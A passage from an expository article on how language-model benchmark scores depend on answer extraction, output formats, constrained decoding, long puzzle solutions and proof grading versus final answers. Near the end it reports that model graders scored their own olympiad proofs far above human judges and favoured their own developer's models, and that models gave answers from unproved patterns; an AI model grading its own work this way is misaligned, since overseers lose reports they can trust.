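| R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 77.6% | 80.7% | 3.1 |

Regeneration gave higher scores than even the rule that suited each model best, and it ranked the Qwen3 models in order of size. Jo and colleagues take that order as a sign of accuracy, but it only matches what most people would expect. Their better evidence is a hand-labelled sample of 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed, where the restated answer matched the human label far more often than the extracted one. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, though, the answer-is-correct rule gave Qwen3-8B 91.9% and regeneration gave it 91.1%.

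The second pass requires an extra model call for every question. It can also produce an answer that differs from the one in the original reply, in which case the evaluator is scoring a second attempt. Between 2.8% and 6.8% of the replies reached the length limit before the reasoning finished, and the second pass produces an answer for these even when the original gave none.

Jo and colleagues tested how much the second pass affects the score by having other models restate the answers. When a 1-billion-parameter model from Google's Gemma family restated Qwen3-32B's answers, the score was 86.9%, almost the same as when Qwen3-32B restated its own. A model that small could hardly have solved the questions itself, so it must mostly have been reading Qwen3-32B's answers. But R1-Distill-Llama-8B's score rose from 68.8% to 72.5% when Qwen3-8B restated its answers, which suggests that a stronger model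 sometimes supplies or corrects an answer. They recommend using the tested model both to answer and to restate.

### Parsing failures and matching failures

Regex grading can fail in two ways. In a parsing failure, the program cannot find an answer in the reply. In a matching failure, it finds the answer but wrongly marks it as different from the reference, as when it compares "2.00" with "2". Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, using 36 open models and 15 tasks. They asked each model to end its reply with "Final answer:" followed by the answer. They used a large language model's verdicts as ground truth, and these agreed with human annotators on 97.5% of a sample of 3,212.

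| Model and type of task | Score error (points) | From parsing | From matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B, open-ended mathematics | −30.4 | −29.0 | −1.4 |
| Qwen3 32B, multiple choice | −23.8 | −0.5 | −23.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B, answers from a passage | −28.7 | 0.0 | −28.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B, multiple choice | +0.1 | −0.1 | +0.2 |

Nearly all the large errors were negative, and their causes differed between models, so no single repair would fix them. A clearer instruction about the "Final answer:" line might help Llama 3 70B, but Qwen3 32B already wrote that line almost every time and still lost 23 points when the program compared its answers with the key. Gemma 3 27B lost its points on passages because its answers were wordy. The program measured overlap in wording with the reference, so a full sentence containing the right name could fail.

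On multiple choice, Qwen3 32B fell about 18 places among the 36 models. Gemma 3 4B rose 6 places because regex grading lowered its competitors' scores, while its own score hardly changed.

The share of replies that a program cannot parse is a poor estimate of how much credit a model has lost. More than 60% of Llama 3 70B's mathematics replies did not follow the required format, but parsing failures lowered its score by only 29 points, so fewer than half of the replies that could not be parsed contained a right answer.

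A looser rule for matching answers can greatly change a model's score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity benchmarks, reports that one model, Primus-Merged, scored 0.3% under exact match and 80.0% under prefix match, which only requires the output to begin with the right answer. Prefix match can give credit for wrong answers, since a reply might start with the right label and then add several wrong ones, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of almost 80 points.

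Many evaluators now use a language model to extract the answers from replies. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (2026) tries five regexes in order, then asks GPT-4o mini for the letter and uses the regex result only as a fallback. On a sample of MMLU questions in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), Qwen3 32B scored 85% with human graders, 84% with a language model and 79% with regexes. It ranked below Gemma 3 27B with regexes but above it with the other two methods.

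Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues trained a small classifier with 210 million parameters to compare replies with reference answers using less compute. It correctly judged 93.7% of replies to the MATH problems, compared with 73.3% for regexes. However, the same large model labelled both the training data and most of the test data, so any mistakes the classifier learned from it would count as correct judgments.

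### Format failure and missing knowledge

A model may score low under strict extraction because it doesn't know the answers or because it doesn't write them in the required form. In *Script Fragmentation and Format*, Bhowmik, Islam and colleagues (2025) tested ten open models on eight benchmarks, in English and in Bengali translation, with instructions to write "Correct Answer:" and then the option. To separate the two causes, they reported exact-match accuracy, a score from a language model judging the meaning of the reply, and a format failure rate, which is the share of replies that did not begin with any valid answer.

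On one set of English science questions, Mistral 7B scored 4.8% by exact match and 67.8% according to the judge. Its format failure rate was 91.4%. DeepSeek-R1 70B, a reasoning model, had the highest English score of the ten models according to the judge, at 93.5%. It scored only 45.8% by exact match because about half of its replies began with reasoning.

These failures were not equally common in both languages, which distorted the comparison between them. Qwen2.5 72B broke the format in 24.7% of its Bengali replies and 0.9% of its English ones. Exact match scored it 29.5 points lower in Bengali than in English, while the judge scored it 8.9 points lower. DeepSeek-R1 70B broke the format more often in English, and exact match scored it 17.9 points higher in Bengali, while the judge scored it 5.7 points lower. Averaging over all ten models hid these errors because they largely cancelled out.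 The average gaps under the two methods were 18.0 and 16.9 points.

The judge also made mistakes. On HellaSwag, where a model picks the best continuation of a text, seven models had exact-match scores between 58% and 91%, but the judge scored them all between 35% and 42%. Most of these models rarely broke the format. Bhowmik and colleagues suspect that the judge marked correct answers wrong because it compared a bare label with the full text of the right continuation. Leaving HellaSwag out did not change the findings for Qwen2.5 72B and DeepSeek-R1 70B.

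Format failure can also look like a lost ability when developers train a model further. Rabern, Mondorf and Plank (2026), in *LogicSkills*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to translate sentences into logical formulas and to construct counterexamples to invalid arguments. They then gave it a task it had not trained on, choosing which of six conclusions follow from some premises. Its accuracy there fell from 36.7% to 21.3%. The score is the product of two quantities:

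score = (share of replies that select an answer) × (accuracy among those replies)

Overall accuracy, the share of questions answered multiplied by the accuracy on those questions, was 0.973 × 0.377 = 0.367 before training and 0.610 × 0.350 = 0.213 afterwards. Nearly all of the drop came from replies that never settled on an answer. Many of these copied out the six conclusions or reasoned in circles in the style of the training examples. The comparison gives little sign that the model had become worse at judging arguments, although the questions it did answer after training may have been easier.

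### How constrained decoding works

Evaluators can prevent most parsing failures with constrained decoding, which makes it impossible for the model to break the format. Before the model chooses each token, software uses the text so far and the rules of the format to work out which tokens could come next. At the start of a JSON object, for example, the next visible character must be an opening brace. The software sets the probability of every token the format does not allow to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The model then chooses from the remaining tokens, and the process repeats until the document is complete.

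If p is the original probability of a permitted token, and Z is the total probability of all permitted tokens at that step, the new probability is

p′ = p / Z

Suppose the right answer to a problem is 12 and the required format permits only numerals. Without this constraint, the model answers "twelve" with probability 0.6, "7" with probability 0.3 and "12" with probability 0.1. A strict grader that accepts only "12" would mark it right 10% of the time, and a lenient grader that also accepts "twelve" would mark it right 70% of the time. The constraint rules out "twelve" and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, so the model answers "7" 75% of the time and "12" 25% of the time. The constraint therefore raises the measured score compared with strict grading of unconstrained answers and lowers it compared with lenient grading.

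*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of the comparison with the strict grader. The probability of the correct answer under the constraint is its original probability divided by the product of the Z values along the way. Since no Z is larger than 1, the constraint can't lower this probability. The proof assumes that the format permits the correct answer, that a right answer in the wrong form counts as wrong, and that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay fixed. If the constraint also affects the reasoning, it can raise or lower the probability of a correct answer.

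The order of the fields in a format can affect reasoning. A model writes from left to right and can't return to an earlier field, so its written reasoning can inform its answer only if "reason" comes before "answer". In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on a task that involves joining the last letters of four names. In JSON mode, a setting meant to produce valid JSON, the model put the answer first in every reply and scored much worse than when the prompt simply asked for JSON.

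### The dispute over format restrictions

Tam and colleagues concluded that format restrictions impair reasoning. They compared plain text with JSON, XML and YAML on three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. Stricter formats generally lowered the reasoning scores, but JSON mode often matched or beat plain text on classification, perhaps because it limited the possible answers. On GSM8K, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in plain text, 74.7% when told to use JSON, and 49.3% when it also had to use particular fields.

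The researchers concluded that parsing errors were not the main cause of such losses. That seems right for GPT-3.5 Turbo, since nearly all its JSON replies were readable. The conclusion is less convincing for Claude 3 Haiku, whose GSM8K score fell from 86.5% in plain text to 23.4% in JSON with set fields. The parser failed on 60% of its JSON replies to GSM8K, enough to account for most of the drop.

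*Say What You Mean* is a rebuttal that Kurt published on behalf of .txt, which makes structured-generation software and so has an interest in the result. Kurt found that the plain-text and JSON conditions had used different prompts. One JSON prompt contained the instruction "must use the tool" but did not describe a tool, mention JSON or list the fields. Kurt also questioned the use of Claude 3 Haiku to extract answers. For the same recorded plain-text replies to the last-letter task, measured accuracy was 35% with a strict regex, 57% with Claude 3 Haiku and 61% with a more flexible set of regexes.

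Kurt then reran the reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts, using the same prompt with and without the constraint. Constrained output scored slightly higher on all three: 78% against 77% on GSM8K, 77% against 73% on last letters, and 44% against 41% on a task that requires tracking swapped objects.

These results covered only one model. *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs* (Castillo, 2024) reproduced them and then tested GPT-4o mini. The formats scored about equally on GSM8K and the last letters task. On the swapped objects task, GPT-4o mini scored 95.1% in plain text and 89.8% with constrained JSON. When the prompt included three worked examples, it scored 92.7% in plain text and 65.9% with constrained JSON. The original experiment was flawed, as Kurt argued, but format could still lower a score even with reasonable prompts.

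Later work has tried to find where the loss occurs. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested ten models and four formats under three conditions: free text, a request for a format, and the same request with constrained decoding. Among the six open models, the request alone lowered scores by an average of 3.9 points, and constrained decoding lowered them by another 1.6. The researchers scored the mathematics answers with a language model because rule-based extraction kept missing right answers inside the markup, which would have exaggerated the loss.

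Asking for a structured format seems to lower accuracy by changing how much the model writes. Structured replies were shorter than free ones in 71% of cases, and right answers most often became wrong where the length changed most. When Lee and colleagues let a model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, though the second pass roughly doubled the number of tokens. Letting the model reason privately before writing the structured reply also recovered most of the loss, but accuracy worsened in 11 comparisons. The models could evidently do much of the reasoning that was missing from their structured replies.

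Three of the four commercial models in the study, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored no lower on average when asked to use a particular format, which suggests that the problem may be temporary. However, when OpenAI's interface forced GPT-5.4 nano to follow an XML grammar, its mathematics score fell by 59 points. It often filled the answer field with a comment about solving the problem instead of the solution. It didn't have this problem with JSON, and Lee and colleagues suspect that its training covered only JSON.

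*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports a different split between the effects of asking for JSON and enforcing its grammar. Across three models, the effect of asking for JSON ranged from a gain of 5.7 points in accuracy to a loss of 3.4. Enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama 3.1 8B. Nguyen and colleagues, who used the same prompt with and without the constraint, found that constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding on average. The proof does not rule out losses like those of Llama 3.1 8B, since a grammar that applies from the first token can alter the reasoning too. Because the results vary this much, evaluators can't apply a standard correction for format and have to test the particular model and software.

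Constraints can also raise a score by doing part of the task. Nguyen and colleagues got their most consistent gains, of up to 17.4 points, from constraints that ruled out impossible answers. On the last-letter task, for example, the software permitted only four-letter answers, so a model that lost count couldn't fail by writing five letters. The resulting score measures the model and the constraint together, which is appropriate if people will use them together but too high for the model alone.

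### When the format is part of the task

Some tasks can't be separated from their format, like those of the company whose software reads only JSON. An agent books a flight by sending a program a message with the date and destination in set fields, and if it leaves out a bracket, the booking fails. Lee and colleagues exclude tool calls and code from their conclusions because format is part of what makes those outputs correct.

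Hospitals have a similar need when they use small models to turn clinical notes into database entries. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction* (Neveditsin, Lingras and Mago, 2025) tested seven models small enough to run on a hospital's own computers, which keeps the notes private. When asked for any relevant medical information, Microsoft's Phi-4 produced output that software could read for 100% of notes in JSON, 61.7% in XML and 44.9% in YAML. Typical errors included missing quotation marks around a blood pressure such as 128/68. When asked only for medications, symptoms or demographics, Phi-4 produced readable output at least 97.8% of the time in every format.

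Hospitals that can choose their format would choose JSON, so Phi-4's trouble with YAML matters only if a hospital's existing software requires YAML. Even then, constrained decoding or a narrower request might solve the problem.

The interface can also prevent the model from reasoning before it answers. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) tested GPT-4o mini on hard mathematics problems. The model scored 34% when the prompt asked for JSON with a long list of fields, 26 points less than when it could reason in free text. When the interface forced it to reply with a function call, it returned only the contents of the call, with no working, and scored 10%. The 10% is the relevant score for a developer whose product forces function calls this way, but the free-text score is a better measure of whether GPT-4o mini can do the mathematics.

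In tests of knowledge or reasoning, the required answer format is usually unrelated to the ability being tested. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues consider format-following important in its own right, but argue that it should not affect scores for mathematics or reading comprehension. *EuroLLM-22B* makes the same argument and would leave minor formatting to dedicated tests of instruction-following, such as IFEval. A model that ignores a format stated in the prompt has failed at something, but readers who see Mistral 7B's score of 4.8% on a science benchmark will take it as a measure of the model's science knowledge, which it greatly understates.

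Valid output is also easy to mistake for good output. Neveditsin and colleagues checked only whether a program could read the entries, so Phi-4 would still have scored 100% if every medication in them were wrong. For the open models Lee and colleagues tested, constrained decoding raised the share of valid replies from 55.7% to 92.2%, while accuracy fell from 57.3% to 55.7%.

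## Puzzles that require thousands of written moves

Some tests require an output so long that writing it is a large part of the task. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, a study in which models had to write out complete solutions to puzzles, the longest of which took thousands of moves. The study reported that the accuracy of reasoning models fell to almost zero once a puzzle passed a certain size. The press covered the result widely, and critics soon replied that the required output had caused much of the fall.

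### Four puzzles and a move-by-move grader

Shojaee and colleagues chose puzzles because models may have seen mathematics benchmark questions during training. People did better on the 2025 AIME exam than on the 2024 one, but models did worse, perhaps because they had trained on the 2024 questions. An evaluator can also make a puzzle larger without changing its rules.

| Puzzle | Task | Size (n) | Moves needed |
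|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2^n − 1 |
| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers on a line with one empty space | Checkers of each colour | (n + 1)² − 1 |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Actor–agent pairs | 11 for n = 3 |
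| Blocks World | Restack blocks in a given order, moving only the top ones | Blocks | Roughly proportional to n |

The main reasoning models were OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The researchers also ran DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet without its reasoning mode, to see what reasoning added. They analysed 25 replies per model at each puzzle size, and allowed the Claude and DeepSeek models up to 64,000 tokens per reply. They kept only replies in the requested format. A program extracted the moves from each reply, and a simulator carried them out in order. Any solution was accepted, not just the shortest, but a single illegal move failed the whole attempt.

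On small puzzles, the models without reasoning matched or beat the reasoning models. The reasoning models were ahead on medium puzzles, and both kinds scored close to zero on large ones. In Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to fail at seven or eight disks. Near the size at which its accuracy collapsed, a model also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, and it usually left most of its token allowance unused. Including a solution algorithm in the prompt made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed reasoning that generalises beyond a certain complexity.

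### The output limit and the impossible puzzles

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), disputed the grading. It estimated that each Tower of Hanoi move takes about ten tokens to write. A puzzle with 15 disks needs 2^15 − 1 = 32,767 moves, or about 330,000 tokens, which is about five times the limit of 64,000. The largest puzzle whose solution fits has 12 disks and takes about 41,000 tokens, leaving 23,000 for reasoning. The original study included puzzles with more than 12 disks, and a score of zero on those does not measure reasoning because the full solution could not fit within the limit.

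Models also sometimes stop before they reach the limit. In an informal replication that Lawsen cites, a model wrote that the pattern continues and that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". A grader that requires every move marks this as a failure, just as it would if the model could not continue.

River Crossing had a worse flaw. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet the study included such puzzles and counted every attempt at them as a failure. Even a correct reply that no solution exists would have failed. In Blocks World, the prompt asked for the shortest solution, but the simulator accepted any valid one. Finding the shortest is much harder, so a model that followed the instructions may have attempted a harder problem than it needed to.

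Lawsen then asked instead for a Lua program that prints the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. The trial was small, and the program is a standard textbook exercise that a model could have reproduced from memory. Grading the program can therefore overestimate how well a model understands the puzzle, just as grading the move list can underestimate it.

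Lawsen credits the model Claude Opus with most of the writing and had to correct the token estimates in the comment's first version, but the comment's points about the largest puzzles are correct. Shojaee and colleagues have since removed Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs.

### Failures below the limit

Neither flaw explains why models failed on smaller puzzles. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models, observes in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that models failed at Tower of Hanoi with eight disks. That solution has only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at ten tokens a move. Lawsen accepts that most models failed well below the limit, and suggests that they stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write.

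The recorded errors do not fit well with the suggestion that models stop early. A model that did so would leave a short list of correct moves, but the simulator usually found a wrong move. The first mistake typically came around move 40 or 50 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

The two sides also disagree about what the test should measure. Khan, Madhavan and Natarajan (2025), in *A Comment On "The Illusion of Thinking"*, describe the results as an "agentic gap" between models limited to writing text and agents that can use tools. Shojaee and colleagues liken a model that solves the puzzle with code to a student who wants to use software in an integration exam. The teacher already has the answer and wants to know whether the student understands the method. Marcus adds that people invented computers to carry out repetitive procedures without errors, so it is reasonable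 to expect the same of an AI system.

The ability to carry out a known procedure is worth testing, especially for work that no short program can do. But the scores are much better evidence about writing long solutions without a mistake than about reasoning in general. According to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026), reasoning models won gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad soon after the Apple study appeared.

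*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) tested both objections in a replication with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep replies short, the model gave only a few Tower of Hanoi moves per reply, and each new prompt started from the position it had reached. In ten trials at each size from three to ten disks, it still failed consistently at about eight disks and above. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from four disks and often moving pieces back and forth without breaking a rule or making progress.

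The River Crossing results changed completely when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues used only solvable puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings. The solution is long but needs little search, because one pair can stay in the boat and ferry the others over, one pair at a time. The hardest case was much smaller, with five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences work. Shojaee and colleagues reply that their models already failed with three pairs, which is solvable in 11 moves. That failure seems genuine, but it was not common to all reasoning models, since Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with puzzles of that size.

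### The arithmetic of exact scoring

Asking for a few moves at a time shortens each reply but still leaves no room for error, because one wrong move anywhere fails the puzzle. If each move is correct with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that all L moves are correct is

P = p^L

A model that gets each move right with probability p = 0.999 would complete all 1,023 moves of the ten-disk puzzle with probability P = 0.36, so it would fail almost two attempts in three.

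| Disks | Moves | Tokens at ten a move | All correct if p = 99% | If p = 99.9% | If p = 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Almost 0% | 2% | 66% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 4% |

Each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, so a graph of accuracy against disks falls steeply even if the model is equally reliable at every move. Accuracy in the Apple results falls even more steeply. A first mistake around move 50 suggests an error rate of about 2% per move. At that rate, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have solved the five-disk puzzle only 53% of the time, but its accuracy was nearly perfect. It also made its first mistake before move 50 with 12 disks, but after move 100 with ten. Its error rate must therefore have depended on the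 size of the puzzle.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, also found that independent errors fit the data badly. They propose that small inaccuracies in a model's attention mechanism, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one, accumulate over a long text. The model writes a wrong token when the accumulated error passes a threshold. Their formula has two parameters: r, a rate of noise, and q, roughly the number of directions in which the model can go wrong. When q is 2, the accuracy on a task of length c simplifies to

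a = 1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

Suppose a model completes 99.3% of tasks that require 50 steps. This formula predicts that it will complete 71% of tasks that require 100 steps and 27% of those that require 200, whereas independent errors would give 99% and 97%. Accuracy can therefore stay near 100% and then drop quickly without any change in how the model approaches the problem.

The researchers tested the full formula on eight tasks and three models, using about 200,000 prompts. In one task, a version of Tower of Hanoi, they shuffled the disk labels to prevent memorisation, and the prompt gave a simple rule for choosing each move. Accuracy still collapsed on long solutions, as the formula predicts. A good fit does not prove that attention errors are the cause, and the formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. The formula did fit once the prompt made the model follow a set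 method, so the model may have been using different methods for numbers of different lengths before that.

### Sudden jumps and all-or-nothing metrics

Exact scoring can also make steady progress look sudden. Suppose three successive models get 99%, 99.9% and 99.99% of moves right. Their scores on the ten-disk puzzle would be about 0%, 36% and 90%. Someone who saw only these scores might think the second model had an ability the first one lacked.

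Researchers were already debating this effect before the Apple study. In 2022, Wei, Tay and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric produced many of these jumps. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, they found that over 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option is the most probable. When they rescored the arithmetic of GPT-3 models by how many tokens of each answer needed changing, performance improved smoothly with model size.

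Wei objected that people who ask for a sum want exactly the right answer, so scores on a metric that rewards near misses may improve without the model becoming more useful. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by their training loss, a measure of how badly they predict text. On several benchmarks, performance stayed at chance level until the loss fell below a certain value, even under continuous metrics. Schaeffer and colleagues had argued only that a jump under an all-or-nothing metric is weak evidence that an ability appeared suddenly, not that abilities never do.

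The Apple study recorded when models made their first mistake, which is a finer measure than its accuracy scores. With ten disks, accuracy was near zero, although models often made about 100 correct moves before their first mistake. The accuracy graph alone does not distinguish these models from one that fails on its first move.

### Planning and execution measured separately

A failed puzzle attempt does not show whether the model chose a bad plan or made a mistake carrying out a good one. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, designed a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary of five-letter words, each assigned a number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total. The words serve as the plan and the dictionary supplies the knowledge needed,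 so any failure is one of execution.

The first tests used open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with one word per turn and no written reasoning. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3 32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. The larger models stayed accurate for considerably more turns than the smaller ones, although their first-turn scores were almost the same.

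Accuracy on each turn also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial histories containing a chosen share of errors. The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the model made at turn 100. Larger models showed this effect too, but Qwen3 models did not when their reasoning mode was on. A mistake can make further mistakes more likely, which is another reason p^L is only a rough guide.

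The researchers then gave reasoning models many words at once and looked for the longest list the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time.

| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

DeepSeek-V3, which answered without reasoning first, could not manage more than six. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about 99.99% accuracy per step and Gemini 2.5 Pro's to about 99.8%. On a ten-step test, both would score at least 98% and look almost equally able. Sinha and colleagues express the relationship as

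H = ln(s) / ln(p)

where H is the number of steps a model can complete with success rate s. For s = 50%, raising p from 99% to 99.9% increases H from 69 steps to 693. Short tests can therefore understate progress just as long, exactly scored ones can exaggerate how suddenly it arrives.

Sinha and colleagues believe that the Apple study mistook failures of execution for failures of reasoning, since the models followed a correct plan for many moves before going wrong. The Tower of Hanoi results support this, because giving the models the algorithm did not help. The Checker Jumping results are harder to interpret because the supplied algorithm was a search that tries moves and backtracks from dead ends. The model still had to find the solution, and writing out the search could take far more steps than the solution itself.

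### Later results on the same puzzles

Later researchers gave the models a complete strategy and asked for one move at a time. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, to solve Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each call to the model contained only the strategy, the current position and the previous move. The software collected several replies for each move and accepted a move when it had three more votes than any other.

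If each reply is right with probability p, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the right move wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. With p = 0.999 and k = 3, the chance of accepting a wrong move is about one in a billion, and the chance of completing the whole puzzle is about 99.9%. Without voting, it would be effectively zero. The software also discarded replies that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong. Format errors, which hide correct answers in many benchmarks, were here a useful sign that the model had become confused.

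Voting works only if the model usually gets each move right. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) found that this condition held for Tower of Hanoi but not for Checker Jumping, where a few positions caused most of the errors. At some of these, o4-mini and GPT-5.2 chose a wrong move more than half the time, so collecting more votes made the wrong move more likely to win. With voting, GPT-5.2 never solved the puzzle with 15 checkers of each colour but solved it with 16 in 96% of runs. The difficult positions also differed between models, which suggests that they reflect quirks of each model more than the difficulty of the puzzle.

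Pushkin and Abbé mostly fixed this problem by having the model write out the next eight moves when the votes disagreed, which gave it a chance to notice and correct a mistake. With this change, GPT-5.2, at a low reasoning setting and without tools, solved every puzzle with 13 to 16 checkers of each colour and 80% of those with 17, which take 323 moves. These scores measure the model together with the software that divides up the task and counts the votes. OpenAI has since released stronger models, so the scores probably understate what current models can do with the same software.

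## Correct final answers and the reasoning behind them

The simulator in the Apple study checked every move of a solution, but most mathematics benchmarks check only the final answer, usually a number. A model can reach the right number by guessing or by relying on a pattern it has not proved, and its score will then overstate how well it can do mathematics. Abstract grid puzzles have a similar problem, because a model can produce the right grid from the wrong rule.

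### Why mathematics benchmarks ask for a number

A program can compare two numbers instantly, while checking a proof requires an expert and a good deal of time. Every answer on the AIME exam is a whole number from 0 to 999. FrontierMath, a benchmark of expert-level problems, asks for short numeric or symbolic answers. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (2026) notes that asking for such answers makes automatic grading practical but is quite different from asking for a research proof.

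*MathArena* (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2025) tests models on new contests soon after the problems come out. The model puts its answer in a box, and a program checks whether it is mathematically equal to the stored answer. A language model repeats the comparison, and a person reviews any case where the program and the language model disagree. These checks prevent most extraction errors, but nobody examines the reasoning.

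A problem from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest for which students qualify partly through AIME, shows how far a guess can go. It asks for every positive whole number k such that

(C(n,0)^k + C(n,1)^k + … + C(n,n)^k) / (n + 1)

is a whole number for every positive n, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. For n = 2, the expression is (2 + 2^k)/3, which is a whole number only when k is even. One line of arithmetic therefore rules out every odd k. Trying k = 2 gives 1, 2, 5 and 14 for the first four values of n. A solver who stops there and answers "all even numbers" is right, but has not shown that every even k works for every n, which is the hard part. A benchmark that asked only for the answer would give this solver full marks.

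### The 2025 grading of olympiad proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) tested 11 reasoning models on all six USAMO problems, starting within hours of the problems' release. They told the models to include every step and warned that stating the result would not be enough. Each model tried each problem four times. The four judges had all been on a national team for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of selection for one. Two of them graded each solution out of seven points, with partial credit, for a maximum of 42 per run.

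The table compares four of the models' results with their scores on two final-answer contests from the same year, AIME and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament (HMMT). The final-answer scores come from a project by Balunovic and colleagues, and *The Mathematician's Assistant* (2025) reports some of them.

| Model | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | USAMO 2025 proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 91.7% | 82.5% | 8.0 of 42 (19%) |
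| o3 | 89.2% | 77.5% | 9.1 of 42 (22%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.5% | 82.5% | 10.3 of 42 (25%) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0% | 41.7% | 2.0 of 42 (5%) |

An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 had the best proof score, 12.6 out of 42 points (30%). The other six models scored 2.0 points or less. One of them, o3-mini, scored 86.7% on AIME but 0.9 points on the proofs.

Grading explains only part of this gap, because USAMO problems are also much harder than AIME problems. The top four models earned most of their points on the two easiest USAMO problems. To isolate the effect of grading, an evaluator would have to grade the same solutions both by their answers and by their proofs, but four of the six USAMO problems have no final answer to grade.

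The mistakes are more direct evidence. The judges recorded the first error in each failed solution, and flawed logic was the most common kind. Solutions often generalized from a pattern in small cases without proving that it always held, which works well in a contest that asks only for a number but fails in a proof. On the problem about k, no model averaged more than 0.3 points out of seven.

The habit of boxing an answer also caused trouble. QwQ, an open model from Alibaba, correctly deduced that all even values of k work, but put only the number 2 in its box. Petrov and colleagues attribute this to training, in which developers often reward a model when a program finds the right answer in a box. Boxed answers are convenient to check and were used both to train these models and to test them, but neither use did much to encourage sound proofs.

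The researchers also asked three models to grade the proofs, giving them the marking scheme and a correct solution. Claude 3.7 and o3-mini scored the proofs far too high. For example, o3-mini gave its own proofs 19.5 points, while the human judges gave them 0.9. The scores from o4-mini were closer to the judges' overall, but it favoured solutions from OpenAI's models, including its own. Evaluators in early 2025 therefore had no cheap substitute for experts when grading proofs.

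### Proof scores a year later

These results quickly went out of date. On the July 2025 IMO, the best models that Balunovic and colleagues tested scored just under 40%, although a special version of Google's Gemini Deep Think reached gold-medal level on the same problems. That December, the official jury of the Putnam competition, an American contest for undergraduates, graded AI solutions with the same marking scheme it used for students. A DeepSeek model working with additional software scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three contestants.

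Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report results for the 2026 USAMO, along with each model's overall score on final-answer contests.

| Model | Final-answer contests | USAMO 2026 proofs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 98.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.8% | 74.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82.3% | 95.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.3% | 47.0% |
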